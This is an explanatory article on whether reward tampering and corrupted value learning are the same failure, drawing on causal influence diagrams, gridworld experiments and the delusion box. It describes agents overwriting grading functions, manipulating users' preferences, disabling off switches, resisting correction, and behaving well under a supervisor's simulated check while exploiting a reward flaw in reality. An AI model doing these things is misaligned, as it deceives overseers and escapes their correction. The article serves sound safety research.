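# Are reward tampering and corrupted value learning the same failure?

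## Reward, learned values and causal diagrams of incentives

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it a number called the reward. The designers choose the reward so that a program that collects a lot of it will also have done the job they had in mind. Reward tampering occurs when the program gets its reward by interfering with whatever produces the number. In value learning, a related approach, the program infers its goal from evidence about what people want, then pursues it. Value learning can be corrupted when the program steers the inference towards wants that are easy to satisfy. Researchers have studied both failures with much the same mathematics, but it is less clear whether they are the same failure, or whether a remedy for tampering would also protect value learning.

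A small example of tampering comes from *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting this kind of behaviour in language models. A model has to solve Countdown, a number puzzle, and can open both its solution file and the test file used to mark it. It replaces the checking function with one that passes every answer, and so gets a perfect score without solving the puzzle.

An assistant that picks films for its user could corrupt the values it learns by changing her taste. It learns her taste from what she watches and how she rates it, and its reward is the match between its picks and the taste it has learned. She likes obscure silent films, which the assistant can rarely find. If it serves her thrillers until she comes to like them, its picks will match nearly every time, without any change to the code. Ward, Everitt and colleagues describe this mechanism for systems that learn from human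 feedback, where a recommender can raise engagement by shifting the user's mood and preferences. They say it is unclear whether current systems manipulate people.

In both cases the agent does better by changing the standard it is judged by than by meeting it. The puzzle is clearly still unsolved, but the film viewer may by now sincerely enjoy thrillers.

### States, policies and three kinds of reward

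The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the world is in a state $S_t$, which for a robot vacuum cleaner might be the positions of the dirt and the furniture. The agent, meaning whatever makes the choices, takes an action $A_t$, and the world moves to a new state with probability $T(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t)$. The name "Markov" marks the assumption that this probability depends only on the current state and action, and not on the route by which the world got there. Each state brings a reward $R_t$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Since chance enters at every step, the agent maximises an average, the expected reward

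$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_m],$$

and a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher one.

This setting assumes that the designers can assign each state a reward so that collecting the most reward amounts to doing the task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) questions that assumption. For an agent acting in the world, the paper suggests treating the state as that of the whole universe, as physics conceives of it. The computer that calculates the reward is then part of the state, so the agent's actions may affect it.

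The reward process is everything that turns the state of the world into the number the agent receives: the sensors, the reward function, and the people or data that update the function. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three things that the textbook setting treats as one. The intended reward function would encourage the agent to do the task the designers want done. The implemented reward function is the one in place at a given time, typically a program on a nearby computer. The observed reward is the number that reaches the agent. If $\Theta_*$ is the intended function and $\Theta_t$ is the one in place at step $t$, the agent observes $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, while the designers would have wanted it to receive $R(S_t; \Theta_*)$. A faulty sensor can also make the observed reward differ from the intended one, because even a good reward function will return the wrong number if its input misrepresents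 the world.

### Gaming and tampering

An agent can collect unintended reward without interfering with the reward process. Suppose the vacuum cleaner earns a point for every gram of dust it picks up. It can earn more points by emptying its bag onto the carpet and picking up the same dust again. The reward process is working as built, but its design is flawed. Everitt and colleagues call this gaming and distinguish it from tampering, which requires inappropriate influence on the reward process itself. The vacuum cleaner would be tampering with the reward function if it rewrote its scoring program to report a tonne of dust, and with the function's input if it pressed down on the scale under its dustbag.

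The word "inappropriate" matters here because the designers may want to revise the reward function, and may want the agent to help. What counts as tampering also depends on where one takes the reward process to end. *RH-Detect* separates reward tampering from what it calls evaluation gaming, and classifies modifying tests as evaluation gaming but overwriting a grading function as tampering. Both look like tampering under Everitt and colleagues' definition, because the tests are part of what turns the work into a score. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) instead divides the field into flawed reward signals and environments with too few constraints, and concedes that the boundary is fuzzy because reward and constraints together define the task. It has no separate category for tampering.

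For the film assistant, the question is whether the user is part of the reward process. Everitt and colleagues evidently think a user can be. They mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence people's emotions to generate more "likes", and say that if this is true, and if the intended task is to serve useful content, then present-day algorithms already tamper with their reward process. By that definition the film assistant tampers too. But two problems that fit the same definition may still need different remedies, and it is much harder to judge whether a change in a person's taste is "inappropriate" than whether an edit to a file is.

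### Learning what to value

The film assistant differs from the vacuum cleaner because nobody wrote down its goal. In value learning, an agent infers from evidence which reward function it should optimise. The evidence can be ratings, spoken instructions, comparisons between two pieces of behaviour, or what a person does.

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a person's behaviour, often an expert's demonstrations, and looks for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for good behaviour.

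In an assistance game, a person and a machine share a reward function that only the person knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed the idea in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The machine gains by learning what the person values, so it has an incentive to watch the person and follow good instructions. However, Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, points out that the machine may ignore instructions if the person is not fully rational or if its prior beliefs about the person's values are inaccurate.

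These methods treat the person's values as a fact to discover. But the evidence comes from that person, and the machine may affect them by talking to them and serving them.

### Causal influence diagrams

Comparing a rewritten test file with an altered taste requires a description that fits both. The main candidate is the causal influence diagram, a graph of the variables in a decision problem, with arrows for direct causal influence and no loops. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds represent the utilities whose expected sum the agent maximises, and circles, known as chance nodes, represent everything else. An arrow into a decision shows what information the agent has when it decides, and a policy may depend only on that information.

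Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, explain the method with a content recommender, which chooses posts for a user and earns utility from clicks. The diagram has five nodes:

- *Original user opinions* is a chance node: what the user thought before seeing any of the posts.
- *Model of user opinions* is another chance node, with an arrow from the original opinions. It stands for what the system has managed to gather about the user.
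- *Posts to show* is the decision. An information arrow runs into it from the model, because the system can consult its model but cannot look into the user's head.
- *Influenced user opinions* is a chance node with arrows from the original opinions and from the posts. People's views depend on what they thought before and on what they have just read.
- *Clicks* is the utility node. It has arrows from the posts and from the influenced opinions, since whether someone clicks depends on what is on offer and on who is looking.

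The decision affects clicks through two routes. The first runs directly from posts to clicks, and the designers are happy with it because people click on things they like. The second runs through the influenced opinions. Users feeling strong emotions may be easier to predict, so a system could raise its click rate by showing posts that provoke those emotions, which the designers do not want.

Missing arrows are as informative as the arrows, because each one is an assumption about the world. For example, there is no arrow from the posts to the original opinions because we assume the system cannot change the past. Any conclusion drawn from the diagram is only as reliable as its assumptions.

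Researchers still use the formalism. For example, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses it to state the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

### The instrumental control incentive

An agent has a reason to influence a variable only if it would gain from controlling it and is able to affect it. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) show in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* why gain alone is too generous a test. A chess program would gain by controlling whether its opponent resigns immediately, but if it can't bring that about, the potential gain explains nothing about its moves. Likewise, a recommender would benefit from choosing its user's original opinions, but it can't.

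The instrumental control incentive repairs this by counting only the control that the agent can exercise through its own decision. The definition uses a nested counterfactual, one "what if" inside another. Take the recommender, and write $X$ for the influenced opinions and $U$ for the clicks. Suppose the system shows the posts that its policy recommends. Now pick some other set of posts, $d$, and work out what the user's opinions would have been after reading $d$. Call that value $X_d$. Then go back to the posts the system actually showed, put $X_d$ in place of the user's actual opinions, and work out the clicks. The result, $U_{X_d}$, is the utility the agent would have had if the variable had taken the value that another decision would have given it, with everything else left as it was. *Agent Incentives* defines an instrumental control incentive on $X$ as present when, for every optimal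 policy $\pi^*$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}^D],$$

where $d$ is some alternative decision and $\mathbf{pa}^D$ is the information the agent has when it decides. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, offer a picture that may be easier to hold on to. Give the agent two copies of its decision, one that acts on the world only through $X$ and one that acts in every other way. If the copy confined to $X$ makes a difference to utility, the incentive is there.

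Carey's thesis uses a chain of variables with values 0 and 1, each copying the one before, and the recommender example fits it well. Suppose posts are 0 (apolitical) or 1 (political), the user's opinion copies the posts, and clicks copy the opinion. The optimal policy shows political posts and gets one click. If the system had shown apolitical posts, the opinion would have been 0. If the opinion were 0 while the posts stayed political, clicks would fall from 1 to 0. The two sides of the formula differ, so this recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion.

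If clicks instead copy the posts directly and ignore the opinion, political posts are still optimal and still earn one click, but swapping in the other opinion makes no difference to the clicks. The system therefore no longer has an incentive to influence the opinion. The diagram can stay the same, because an arrow means only that one variable may depend on another. The user still ends up political, as a side effect of the system maximising clicks. Carey treats such effects separately, as impact incentives, and gives a realistic example in which persuasive videos may be ones that people would have clicked on anyway, before their preferences changed.

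### What the graph can settle

Calculating nested counterfactuals requires numbers that designers seldom have. The main result of *Agent Incentives* is that designers can get part of the answer from the graph alone. A diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. A diagram "admits" the incentive if at least one assignment of functions and probabilities to the diagram produces it.

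If no path leads from the decision to $X$, then $X$ has the same value whatever the agent does, so $X_d$ equals $X$ and the swap changes nothing. If no path leads from $X$ to the utility, the swap may change $X$ but cannot change the utility. Either way, the two sides of the formula are equal, so there is no incentive. The rest of the proof builds an example in which the incentive does exist, using much the same chain of copied zeros and ones.

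In the recommender's diagram, only the influenced opinions and the clicks lie on such a path. Everitt and colleagues then show how a designer could cut the path through opinions by rewarding the clicks that a separately trained model of the user's preferences predicts, rather than real clicks. The system then gains no reward from changing the user's opinions, but still gains reward from showing posts that suit the user. Everitt and colleagues add that the model must predict what the user would click with their original opinions. If the model has absorbed the effect of earlier posts on those opinions, the system again has an incentive to change them.

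If the diagram is correct and has no path that meets the criterion, the agent has no incentive, however clever it becomes. A path shows only that an incentive is possible. As Everitt and colleagues write in their work on tampering, a diagram can establish the absence of an instrumental goal but never its presence. Carey adds that we don't yet know how often an incentive exists when the graph allows one. He suspects a proof might be possible along the lines of an older result on statistical dependence, which showed that variables a graph allows to be dependent are dependent in almost all models. Even with such a proof, the diagram would not show how strong the incentive is. This matters in practice because a path through a user's opinions could represent a trivial effect or the system's main source of clicks.

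The result also depends on the choice of diagram. Carey gives an example that he credits to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A Q-learner is a program that keeps an estimate of how much reward each action will bring and takes the action with the highest estimate. If the diagram treats the whole program as the agent and real reward as its utility, the future state of the world lies on a path from decision to utility. If it treats only the inner step that picks the highest estimate as the agent, with the estimate itself as the utility, the path disappears. Both diagrams describe the same physical system, and any harm it does to the world is the same. So a diagram without the path is reassuring only if there is some independent reason to think it is the right one. Designers can often judge this fairly well, since many of the arrows follow from how they built the system and its objective.

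On this account, the rewritten test file and the thriller habit have the same causal structure. In both, a path runs from the agent's decision to the score, through the checking function in the first case and the user's taste in the second. Carey lists reward function tampering and user manipulation as special cases of the instrumental control incentive. This is the best reason to think that a single causal analysis could cover both.

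### From one decision to many

The criterion as proved in *Agent Incentives* applies to diagrams with one decision, but an agent in a Markov decision process makes many. The usual solution is to treat the choice of a policy, a complete rule for acting at every step, as a single decision made before anything happens. The decision node then represents the policy, and the theorem applies unchanged.

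Everitt and colleagues note that this move makes it impossible to say which of the agent's actions an incentive belongs to. They also discuss the alternative of examining one decision at a time while holding the policy at all the others fixed. This keeps that detail, but assuming a fixed policy can be artificial because real policies adapt.

An agent's incentive at one decision can depend on its other decisions, as in Carey's example of a combination lock. The code is 9-9, and the agent gets a utility of 1 if both digits are right. It has an incentive to control the second dial if it has set the first digit to 9, but not if it has set it to 8, because the second dial then can't affect its utility. Carey still recovers a useful guarantee by turning every decision except one into a chance node and applying the single-decision criterion to the resulting diagram. If the diagram has no path that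 meets the criterion, the remaining decision carries no such incentive, whatever policy the agent follows elsewhere.

Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, extend closely related models to decisions that recur indefinitely, with later rewards discounted. The order of events matters for tampering because an early action may change the reward function the agent will use to choose its later ones. A diagram that combines all the actions into one policy does not show which of them the agent has an incentive to use for tampering.

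## Changing the reward function

To keep track of the order of events, Everitt and colleagues give the implemented reward function $\Theta_t$ a node of its own at every step. The function at the next step follows the distribution

$$P(\Theta_{t+1} \mid \Theta_t, \Theta_*, S_t, A_t).$$

The intended function $\Theta_*$ appears here because the user may correct the implemented function, and these corrections reflect what the user wants. The action $A_t$ appears because the agent may also affect the implemented function, either by editing it directly or by influencing whether and how the user corrects it.

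Some of this influence is proper, so the designers have to state which combinations of state and action they regard as acceptable. Everitt and colleagues call this set the intended conditions. An agent tampers with its reward function when it gets unintended reward by breaking those conditions.

This definition covers both an agent that rewrites a line of code and one that misleads the person who maintains the code. In a 2019 draft, Everitt and colleagues treated feedback tampering, the corruption of the human feedback that trains a reward function, as a separate problem. The 2021 paper puts it under reward function tampering and keeps only one other category, for agents that give the function false information about the world. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) still uses this two-way split. The merger makes sense in the diagram because both kinds of interference act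 through $\Theta_{t+1}$, but that doesn't mean one remedy works for both.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the definition with a gridworld, a small board on which the agent moves one tile at a time. It can push rocks and diamonds around, and the designers want diamonds but no rocks in a goal area. The reward at each step is

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t}\cdot(\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t}\cdot(\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

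Each parameter is either $+1$ or $-1$. The intended setting is $+1$ for diamonds and $-1$ for rocks, but the agent starts with the opposite setting, which rewards rocks. Three tiles can change the parameters. When the agent walks over the user's tile, both parameters are set to their intended values. The other two tiles are the parameters themselves, and each changes sign whenever the agent steps on it. The agent is intended not to walk around the user or step on either parameter tile.

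A standard reinforcement learning agent, which maximises the reward it will observe, does best by getting both parameters to $+1$ and then collecting both rocks and diamonds. A single step on the diamond parameter is enough to do this, as long as the agent stays away from the user. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, it then observes a reward of 2 at every step, whereas the intended function would give 0.

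In the causal influence diagram, this incentive is the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$, where the first action affects the next reward through the function that calculates it. The designers want the agent to earn its reward along $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$ instead, by changing where the diamonds are. A standard agent can use either path and has no reason to favour the one the designers prefer.

The path shows only that the agent may have a reason to tamper. If the function in place already gave the highest possible reward in every state, for example, the agent would have nothing to gain. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that the incentive is certain under a stronger assumption. In the proof, the agent has an action called REWIRE that fixes every future reward at some value $\bar{r}$. If $\bar{r}$ is higher than any reward the agent could earn legitimately, then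 REWIRE beats every alternative, whatever the agent believes about the state of the world, and an optimal agent takes it whenever it can. The result depends almost entirely on this assumption, which the gridworld doesn't satisfy because an agent that has tampered there still has to push things into the goal area. The assumption is fairly natural, though, for a program whose reward is just a number in memory.

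### Judging the future by the present function

Everitt and colleagues don't expect locking away or encrypting the reward function to keep working as agents become more capable. Designers also can't rely on a tampering penalty written into the function, because the penalty no longer applies once the agent has installed a new function. Everitt and colleagues therefore look for ways to remove the agent's reason to tamper.

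They trace one such idea to Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003). A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It judges usefulness by a utility function, which is also part of the code, so the machine could in principle rewrite that too. But Schmidhuber points out that it can do so only if the new utility function is provably better according to the old one.

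Everitt and colleagues call the general principle current-reward-function optimisation. At step $k$, a standard agent chooses its actions to maximise the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t),$$

which scores each future state with the function that will be in place at that time. The modified agent maximises

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k),$$

which scores every future state with the function in place now. Only a subscript has changed, but the agent no longer gains by installing a more generous function, because that function's scores don't count in the decision to install it. The agent can't tamper with $\Theta_k$ either, since $\Theta_k$ is in place before it acts.

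The change also affects what the agent must be able to do. A standard agent can work by predicting the reward it will receive, but the modified agent has to predict states and then evaluate them with its present reward function. It therefore needs a reward function that it can query about situations that haven't happened.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, had earlier proved how much depends on the choice of function. Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug. It can submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Utilities in their model lie between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts later ones by a factor $\gamma$ per step. If it values each future moment by the function it will have at that moment, the command brings

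$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma},$$

and no way of playing chess can bring more. If instead the agent judges by its present function and foresees how the command would change its play, it won't submit the command, because its future self would win fewer games.

Hibbard had already shown in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent of this second kind will not change its utility function, but he assumed that it modifies itself only for a strict gain. Under the 2016 theorem, every optimal policy makes only harmless modifications, however the agent breaks ties. This result is more useful for safety because designers need to rule out harmful modifications. The theorem covers only the utility function, so the chess player might still alter the program that reports the state of the board, which is a problem of false inputs.

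### Two variants

An agent that always uses its current reward function can undo its own work. It may push several rocks into the goal area, then acquire a function that rewards diamonds and push the rocks out again. Everitt and colleagues call this time inconsistency, and they distinguish agents that account for it when planning from agents that don't.

A TI-considering agent (TI for time inconsistency) does allow for it. It plans backwards from the last step, working out what it would do under each reward function it might have by then, and uses this to predict where its earlier choices lead. In the gridworld, it starts with a function that rewards rocks. If it passes the user, it will spend the rest of the episode gathering diamonds, each worth $-1$ by its present function. So it walks around the user, keeps off the parameter tiles and gathers rocks. In the diagram, the incentive runs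 $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$, with $R_3$ scored by the first function. The agent has a reason to influence $\Theta_2$ only because $\Theta_2$ will guide its next action. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued along these lines in 2008 that sufficiently intelligent systems would protect their goals from change.

This agent never edits its reward function, but it still tampers by the definition Everitt and colleagues started from, because it walks around the user, which breaks one of the two intended conditions.

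A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its present reward function will guide all its later actions. Everitt and colleagues adapt the idea from work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong on agents that people can safely interrupt. In the gridworld, this agent sets out to gather rocks. The user is on its direct route and will correct its reward function, but the agent's plan ignores the correction, so it has no reason to make a detour. After the correction, the agent makes a new plan with the corrected function and gathers diamonds, as the designers intended. The diagram of its first decision has no path from $\Theta_2$ to any reward that the decision takes into account.

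The TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to avoid or seek correction. It is corrected here only because the user is standing in its way. If the user had been in a far corner, the agent would have gone on gathering rocks.

Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the variants depends on whether it matters more that the agent protects its reward function from accidents or that it lets the user change the function. Under the 2016 theorems, an agent that ignores the effects of self-modification is indifferent to modifying itself, so it may damage its own circuitry. An agent that accounts for those effects will instead resist designers who want to repair a badly specified function.

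Such an agent may also resist learning. Suppose its utility function changes as it learns more about what people want. The agent judges every such change by its current function, so it expects its future self to pursue the wrong goal. Its best option is then to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. In this case, a remedy for tampering makes value learning worse.

### What the variants assume

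Neither variant is safe unless the reward function is fairly isolated from the rest of the world. Everitt and colleagues state this requirement as three assumptions, each of which corresponds to arrows missing from the diagram.

The reward function has to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If other agents can read it, they may be more willing to cooperate with an agent whose reward function favours cooperation. The agent could then gain, even as measured by its current reward function, from rewriting that function to get their cooperation.

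The reward function also has to be uninformative about how the world will develop. If the user's reaction to a changed function would reveal something useful, a TI-considering agent may tamper just to see the reaction. TI-ignoring agents don't need this assumption, as long as they plan as if they will never observe later reward functions.

Finally, the reward function has to be state-based, meaning that the reward for a given step may depend on the state of the world at that step but not on which reward function is in place then. Designers can easily break this assumption while trying to discourage tampering, for example by deducting points whenever the reward function changes. A correction from the user is also a change, so even a TI-ignoring agent would then have a reason to walk around the user.

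Everitt and colleagues concede that many real settings won't fully satisfy these assumptions, and suggest judging case by case how much that matters. A reward function in a file on a secure computer may come close to being private. If the standard is a film viewer's own taste, it can't be private, because it affects what she watches and recommends to her friends regardless of what the assistant does.

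### Which learning algorithms resemble which variant

TI-considering and TI-ignoring agents are idealised planners, while most real agents learn by trial and error. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies what common learning algorithms do when something interferes with the actions they select, such as a supervisor who overrides them. None of its experiments changes a reward function, but it addresses the similar question of whether a learner takes into account that its current policy may no longer fully control its actions in the future.

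Q-learning adjusts its estimate of an action's value towards

$$R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(S', a'),$$

the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $S'$. The maximum carries an assumption that the agent will be free to take that best action, even if a supervisor in fact prevents it. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning, given enough experience of every action in every state, converges on the policy that would be optimal if nobody ever interfered.

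Sarsa, another standard algorithm, replaces Q-learning's maximum with the value of the agent's next action. When a supervisor can step in, "next action" could mean two things. Empirical Sarsa uses the action the agent carries out, so it learns to allow for interference in later steps but not in the current one. Virtual Sarsa uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy and ends up with the same policy as Q-learning. Evolution strategies try out whole policies and favour those that earn the most reward, so they take every effect of the interference into account.

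Langlois and Everitt built an environment to show these differences. The agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality. In simulation it gets 0 for completing the task and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the reward function. In reality these rewards are 2 and 3. Whenever the agent enters the real task, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor makes the agent abort, which gives it a reward of $-3$. They also tested the algorithms on two gridworlds adapted from earlier work. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent before it reaches its goal unless the agent first disables an off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its moves are random.

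| Algorithm | Simulated and real task | Off switch | Whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Chooses reality, exploits the flaw in both settings | Leaves it alone | Drinks |
| Virtual Sarsa | Chooses reality, exploits the flaw in both settings | Leaves it alone | Drinks |
| Empirical Sarsa | Chooses simulation, exploits the flaw in both settings | Disables it | Avoids |
| Evolution strategies | Chooses reality, exploits the flaw only there | Disables it | Avoids |

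In the first environment, each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. The supervisor repeatedly caught Q-learning and virtual Sarsa, which earned close to $-3$ per episode, although doing the task as intended in reality would have earned about 2. Empirical Sarsa went to the simulation, where nobody checks, and earned about 1. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which behaves as intended in the simulated check and then exploits the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt suggest that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are arguably the best of the four despite their low reward, because they make the flaw in the reward function obvious to the supervisor.

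Because Q-learning learns as if its later choices will take effect, it leaves the off switch alone but also drinks the whisky. This is close to the trade-off between TI-ignoring and TI-considering agents, where an agent that tolerates correction is also careless about accidents. Designers can sometimes avoid this trade-off by choosing how to present the interference to the learner. If the learner records the move it selected instead of the random move that replaced it, it treats the effects of drunkenness as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky.

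Jan Leike and colleagues, who designed the original gridworlds, guessed that the difference lay between on-policy algorithms, which learn about the policy they are following, and off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning, which can learn about another policy. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it is on-policy and still ignores interference. The difference depends on the objective that the algorithm satisfies in the long run.

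The classification isn't complete either. Langlois and Everitt also tried REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm, on a choice between three options worth 1, 0 and $-1$, in an environment that tends to carry out the options the policy makes least likely. Evolution strategies learned to favour the worst option and earned 0.55 on average. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa kept choosing the best option and earned $-0.46$. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the best and middle options and earned $-0.54$. Langlois and Everitt leave a precise account of its behaviour to future work. This is a significant gap because developers mostly use policy-gradient methods to train language models by reinforcement learning.

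Everitt and colleagues cautiously extend the connection to reward functions, suggesting that some variants of Sarsa may be naturally TI-considering and that Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring. This does not make Q-learning safe from reward function tampering. If it trains on observed reward, and the reward parameters are part of the state it sees, changing them is just another way to affect the world. By Langlois and Everitt's convergence result, it would learn to step on the parameter tiles like any standard agent. To get a TI-ignoring agent, the designers would still have to score its experience with the current reward function.

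### Whether the definition can be purely formal

An older and looser word for this family of failures is wireheading, after the idea of stimulating the brain's pleasure centres through a wire. Armstrong (2019), in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, imagines an AI system that is rewarded when a human inspector presses a button. The inspector is supposed to press it if the system seems to be behaving well. The system tricks the inspector into pressing it, which looks like a clear case of wireheading. But suppose the inspector is a meddlesome official, and the designers want the button pressed so that the official will go away. Then the same software is doing what its designers want when it tricks the inspector.

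Everitt and colleagues' definition classifies both cases correctly. In the first, the intended function rewards good behaviour, the button is only a stand-in for it, and tricking the inspector breaks the intended conditions, so this is tampering. In the second, the intended function rewards a pressed button, so the observed reward is the intended one and there is no tampering. But the definition distinguishes the cases only because the designers supply $\Theta_*$ and the intended conditions. The program, its actions, their effects and the observed rewards are identical in both cases, so a definition that used only those would misclassify one of them.

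Everitt and colleagues accept that nobody can identify reward function tampering from an ordinary Markov decision process, because nothing in it marks one part of the state as the reward function. Without its labels, the gridworld has two tiles that change what rocks and diamonds are worth, and in a computer game, stepping on them would be good play. The causal diagram would still contain the path $A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$. Such a diagram can therefore show that an agent may have an incentive to influence something, but the designers have to say whether the agent is allowed to influence it.

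Armstrong offers a second definition in *Defining AI wireheading*. He objects that researchers usually set up a particular situation, often with a causal diagram, and label one kind of violation in it as wireheading. He thinks the label is correct in those situations but that this approach misses other cases. In his own definition, an agent wireheads if it manipulates some "narrow measurement channel" instead of pursuing the goal that the channel is supposed to measure, and the channel then stops measuring that goal. This definition doesn't require the channel to be named in advance.

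Armstrong's example is an AI system whose task is to raise air pressure. It wireheads if it rewrites its reward counter, threatens the people who decide its reward, or builds a small dome around every barometer and pumps in air. Filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide would be disastrous, but it isn't wireheading, because the pressure really does go up. In Everitt and colleagues' terms it would be reward gaming, because the reward process is still working as built. Armstrong admits that the boundary isn't sharp. The domes could grow and merge until one covers the planet, and at some point the system would stop manipulating a measurement and start changing the atmosphere. One reader replied that the halfway cases might never arise, because no reasonably simple goal would make medium-sized domes the best plan. Even so, someone has to judge what counts as narrow, and that depends on what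 the goal was.

Armstrong suspects that the corresponding failures in value learning also depend on at least a partial specification of what people want. This is especially awkward for value learning, whose purpose is to find out what people want. Before the film assistant has learned what a viewer likes, its designers would have to decide which influences on her taste are acceptable.

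## Deceiving the reward function's inputs

An agent can collect unintended reward without changing its reward function, because the function depends on information about the world, usually from sensors. Everitt and colleagues define input tampering as inappropriate influence on that information, as when the vacuum cleaner presses down on the scale under its dustbag.

In another version of the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, the agent views the board through a camera, and the reward depends on the diamonds that appear in the image. The agent can push diamonds into the goal area or stick pictures of diamonds on its own lens, and a picture earns as much reward as a real diamond.

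The causal diagram now needs two more nodes at each step. The observation $O_t$ is what the camera records, and the observation function $\Theta^O_t$ determines how that record depends on the state of the world. The agent's action can change the observation function at the next step, for example by putting something on the lens.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), gave an early formal model of this failure. Their delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent modify its own inputs. Each action has two parts: an ordinary action, which goes to the outside world, and a small program $d_t$, which goes to the box. The world sends back an observation $o^e_t$, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives

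$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

At first the program passes everything through unchanged.

Ring and Orseau ask which of four idealised agents would use the box. A reinforcement learning agent receives its reward as part of the observation, so it can program the box to replace that part with 1, the maximum. It doesn't know at the start that the box exists. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the box existing, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if there is a box and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $p$. Not using it is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, which allows for the agent earning the maximum in every world without a box. The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when

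$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If the agent earns half the maximum reward honestly, it needs to be about 67% sure of the box. If it earns nine-tenths, it needs to be about 91% sure. Earning reward honestly delays the delusion but doesn't prevent it, because the agent can explore until it is sure enough.

A goal-seeking agent gets its utility once, when its observations satisfy a fixed goal, and gets more if this happens sooner. It therefore programs the box to produce the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the goal. A prediction-seeking agent gets utility for predicting its observations correctly, so it makes the box output something predictable. The exception is a knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many hypotheses about the world as possible. It will not consistently use the box, because it learns nothing from output it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau present most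 of these results as arguments rather than full proofs.

The goal-seeking agent best matches input tampering, since its goal stays fixed while its observations change. The reinforcement learning agent overwrites the reward itself, which Everitt and colleagues would count as reward function tampering because they include tampering with the function's output as well as its code.

Ring and Orseau give a reason to think that an agent that feeds itself fake observations could still be dangerous. In their second model, the world can also rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, a reinforcement learning agent that gets the maximum reward from the box can lose it only if its code changes, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose sole aim is to survive. It can leave its other observations unchanged, so it still knows what is happening around it. A goal-seeking agent has to blind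 itself to use the box, so it may first look for a safe state, which it could reach by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

### Why fixing the reward function doesn't help

Current-reward-function optimisation removes the gain from installing a more generous function, but a picture on the lens doesn't require a new function. The agent at step $k$ now maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(O_t; \Theta_k),$$

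and the function already in place, $\Theta_k$, gives full marks to an image of a diamond. In the diagram, the tampering path is $A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$. It passes through the observation function and never touches a later reward function, so the remedy leaves it open. Ring and Orseau had noted in a footnote that a Gödel machine, the self-rewriting program behind this remedy, would still use the delusion box.

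Everitt and colleagues considered using the same trick for the camera in their 2019 draft, with the agent judging future states by what its present camera would show, but decided against it. Designers can let an agent query its reward function because that function is just a program. The relation between the world and a camera image is usually far more complex and outside the designers' control.

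### Rewarding the whole history

A reward function could instead take as input everything the agent has done and observed so far. If the history shows that the agent stuck a picture on its lens, the function can give no reward for the diamonds that appear afterwards.

In principle, some function of this kind will get the task done. For example, the designers could reward the agent whenever it takes the action that a good policy would take after the same history. But they would have to know the good policy already, and they might as well install it directly. They would also need some way to summarise histories, because even with only four possible moves and two possible images, there are over a billion histories of ten steps.

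### Rewarding beliefs about the world

Bill Hibbard's proposal in *Model-based Utility Functions* provides such a summary. He introduces it with the example of his dogs, which are out of sight as he writes. He can't hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he is content. He is evaluating his mental model of the dogs, although he built that model from observations. If he watches a film in the evening, he will see things that aren't happening, but they will only update his model of a make-believe world.

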